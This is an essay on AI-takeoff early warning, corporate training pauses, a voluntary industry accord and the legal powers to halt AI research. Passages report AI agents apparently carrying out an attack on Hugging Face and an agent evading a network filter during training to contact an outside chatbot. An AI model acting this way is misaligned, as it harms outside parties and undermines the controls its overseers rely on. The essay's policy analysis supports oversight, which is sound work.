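Governments had plenty of warning that something like COVID-19 could happen. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned in *A World at Risk* of a fast-moving pandemic caused by a respiratory pathogen. That year the US health department rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic that began in China. The exercise, Crimson Contagion, exposed confusion about who was in charge and likely shortages of supplies. Yet in October the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries.

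Detecting COVID-19 did not ensure a fast response either. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments waited until March to take strong measures. South Korea acted sooner. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it had changed its rules to let officials approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved their first COVID-19 test on 4 February.

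Experts had foreseen the kind of event but not its date, and AI forecasters are in roughly the same position today. South Korea's advantage came from having a procedure ready and having just suffered a smaller outbreak, not from a better forecast. Nobody has lived through a small AI takeoff, but AI incidents might similarly prepare the people who have to deal with them.

Better records inside a company are useful as a warning only if somebody is watching them. The best test of this so far is the Hugging Face attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July 2026 and which Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI had the best access to the evidence, but it did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

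OpenAI did act once it knew of a problem. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. In September, an agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

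These pauses are evidence against the view that a company in a race will never stop. But the reasons OpenAI gave were what its agents had done and what its models might be able to do, not the speed of its research. An acceleration might not produce an incident until it was far along. Stopping would also become harder as research sped up. A company that pauses for two weeks loses two weeks of progress at today's pace, but at ten times the pace it would lose the equivalent of 20 weeks, and its rivals may not stop.

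Fear of rivals has already weakened one trigger for a pause. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic has still stopped some work voluntarily, and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Companies seem willing to make short pauses that they control, but less willing to commit to a pause whose length depends on the evidence.

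An agreement among all the companies could remove the fear of falling behind, but their current one is weak. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and focused largely on internal and external safety audits, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". If auditors reported an acceleration at one of these companies, it could continue without breaking any law. The accord might still be useful if the auditors collected comparable figures, since a later law could attach consequences to those figures.

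Public opinion may matter more than the accord. AP reports a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A government that wanted to act on a warning would probably find public support if it had measures ready. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House of Representatives plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Its members would mainly assess causes and inform Congress, but they can't order a company to stop.

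### When knowing more could do harm

A convincing signal of a takeoff would reach rivals as well as regulators. If one company learned that another's research had begun to accelerate, it might cut back on safety to catch up. The signal could also prompt a government to strike first if it feared a rival would gain a decisive lead. Because of this second danger, Chan and colleagues want countries to clarify in advance whether and how they would deter each other.

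In the earlier example, an unprepared takeoff would cause a loss of 20, of which preparation could save 10. At a 5 per cent chance of takeoff, the expected loss is 1 without the signal and about 0.74 with it. If news of the signal made companies race and raised that chance, the signal would still be worth having as long as the chance stayed below about 7 per cent. An increase of two percentage points is plausible, so the objection can't be dismissed.

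Secrecy is only a partial solution, because companies already watch each other's models and hire each other's staff, and a government that can't see what a rival is doing may assume the worst. Confidential reports to regulators would spread less information than a public announcement. Countries could reassure each other by sharing information about incidents and agreeing on norms. Better knowledge can also slow a race. A country would have less reason to hurry, or to attack, if it learned that a four-month lead would not become decisive.

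Another objection is that the companies will know first and will decide what everyone else hears. Anthropic says its Institute will share more detailed information about how AI has sped up its work, but the Institute belongs to the company it studies. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, and a company can sincerely want regulation while preferring a version that suits it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would have registered outside evaluators regularly review each large developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

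The companies' advantage is a reason to put outsiders inside them. Giving up on foresight would increase that advantage. Employees could also provide a check. California protects whistleblowers, but Kwon and Casper note that the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that research had suddenly sped up might not be covered, and an acceleration by itself is not a violation that anyone could report.

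Powers to slow research raise a more serious problem, since a government could use them to favour one company. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate the chief executive, who had resigned days earlier. A president willing to do that might also be tempted to rule that only a favoured company's competitors were dangerous.

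Anthropic's draft would limit this danger by allowing only the Department of Commerce to seek a halt, and only from a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. These conditions would make the power hard to abuse, but also almost useless against an acceleration in AI research. If research had just become three times as fast, it might create such a risk within months, but a judge could reasonably find that the risk was not near enough to justify a halt.

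A government could get around part of this problem by requiring stronger safeguards for stronger powers. Evidence of an acceleration could be enough for officials to demand weekly reports or send in more auditors, because mistakes would do little harm and be easy to correct. A short pause could require a judge's approval, apply to every company above the same threshold and lapse after a few weeks. Longer restrictions would need a vote in the legislature, which could debate them during the pause instead of after the takeoff.
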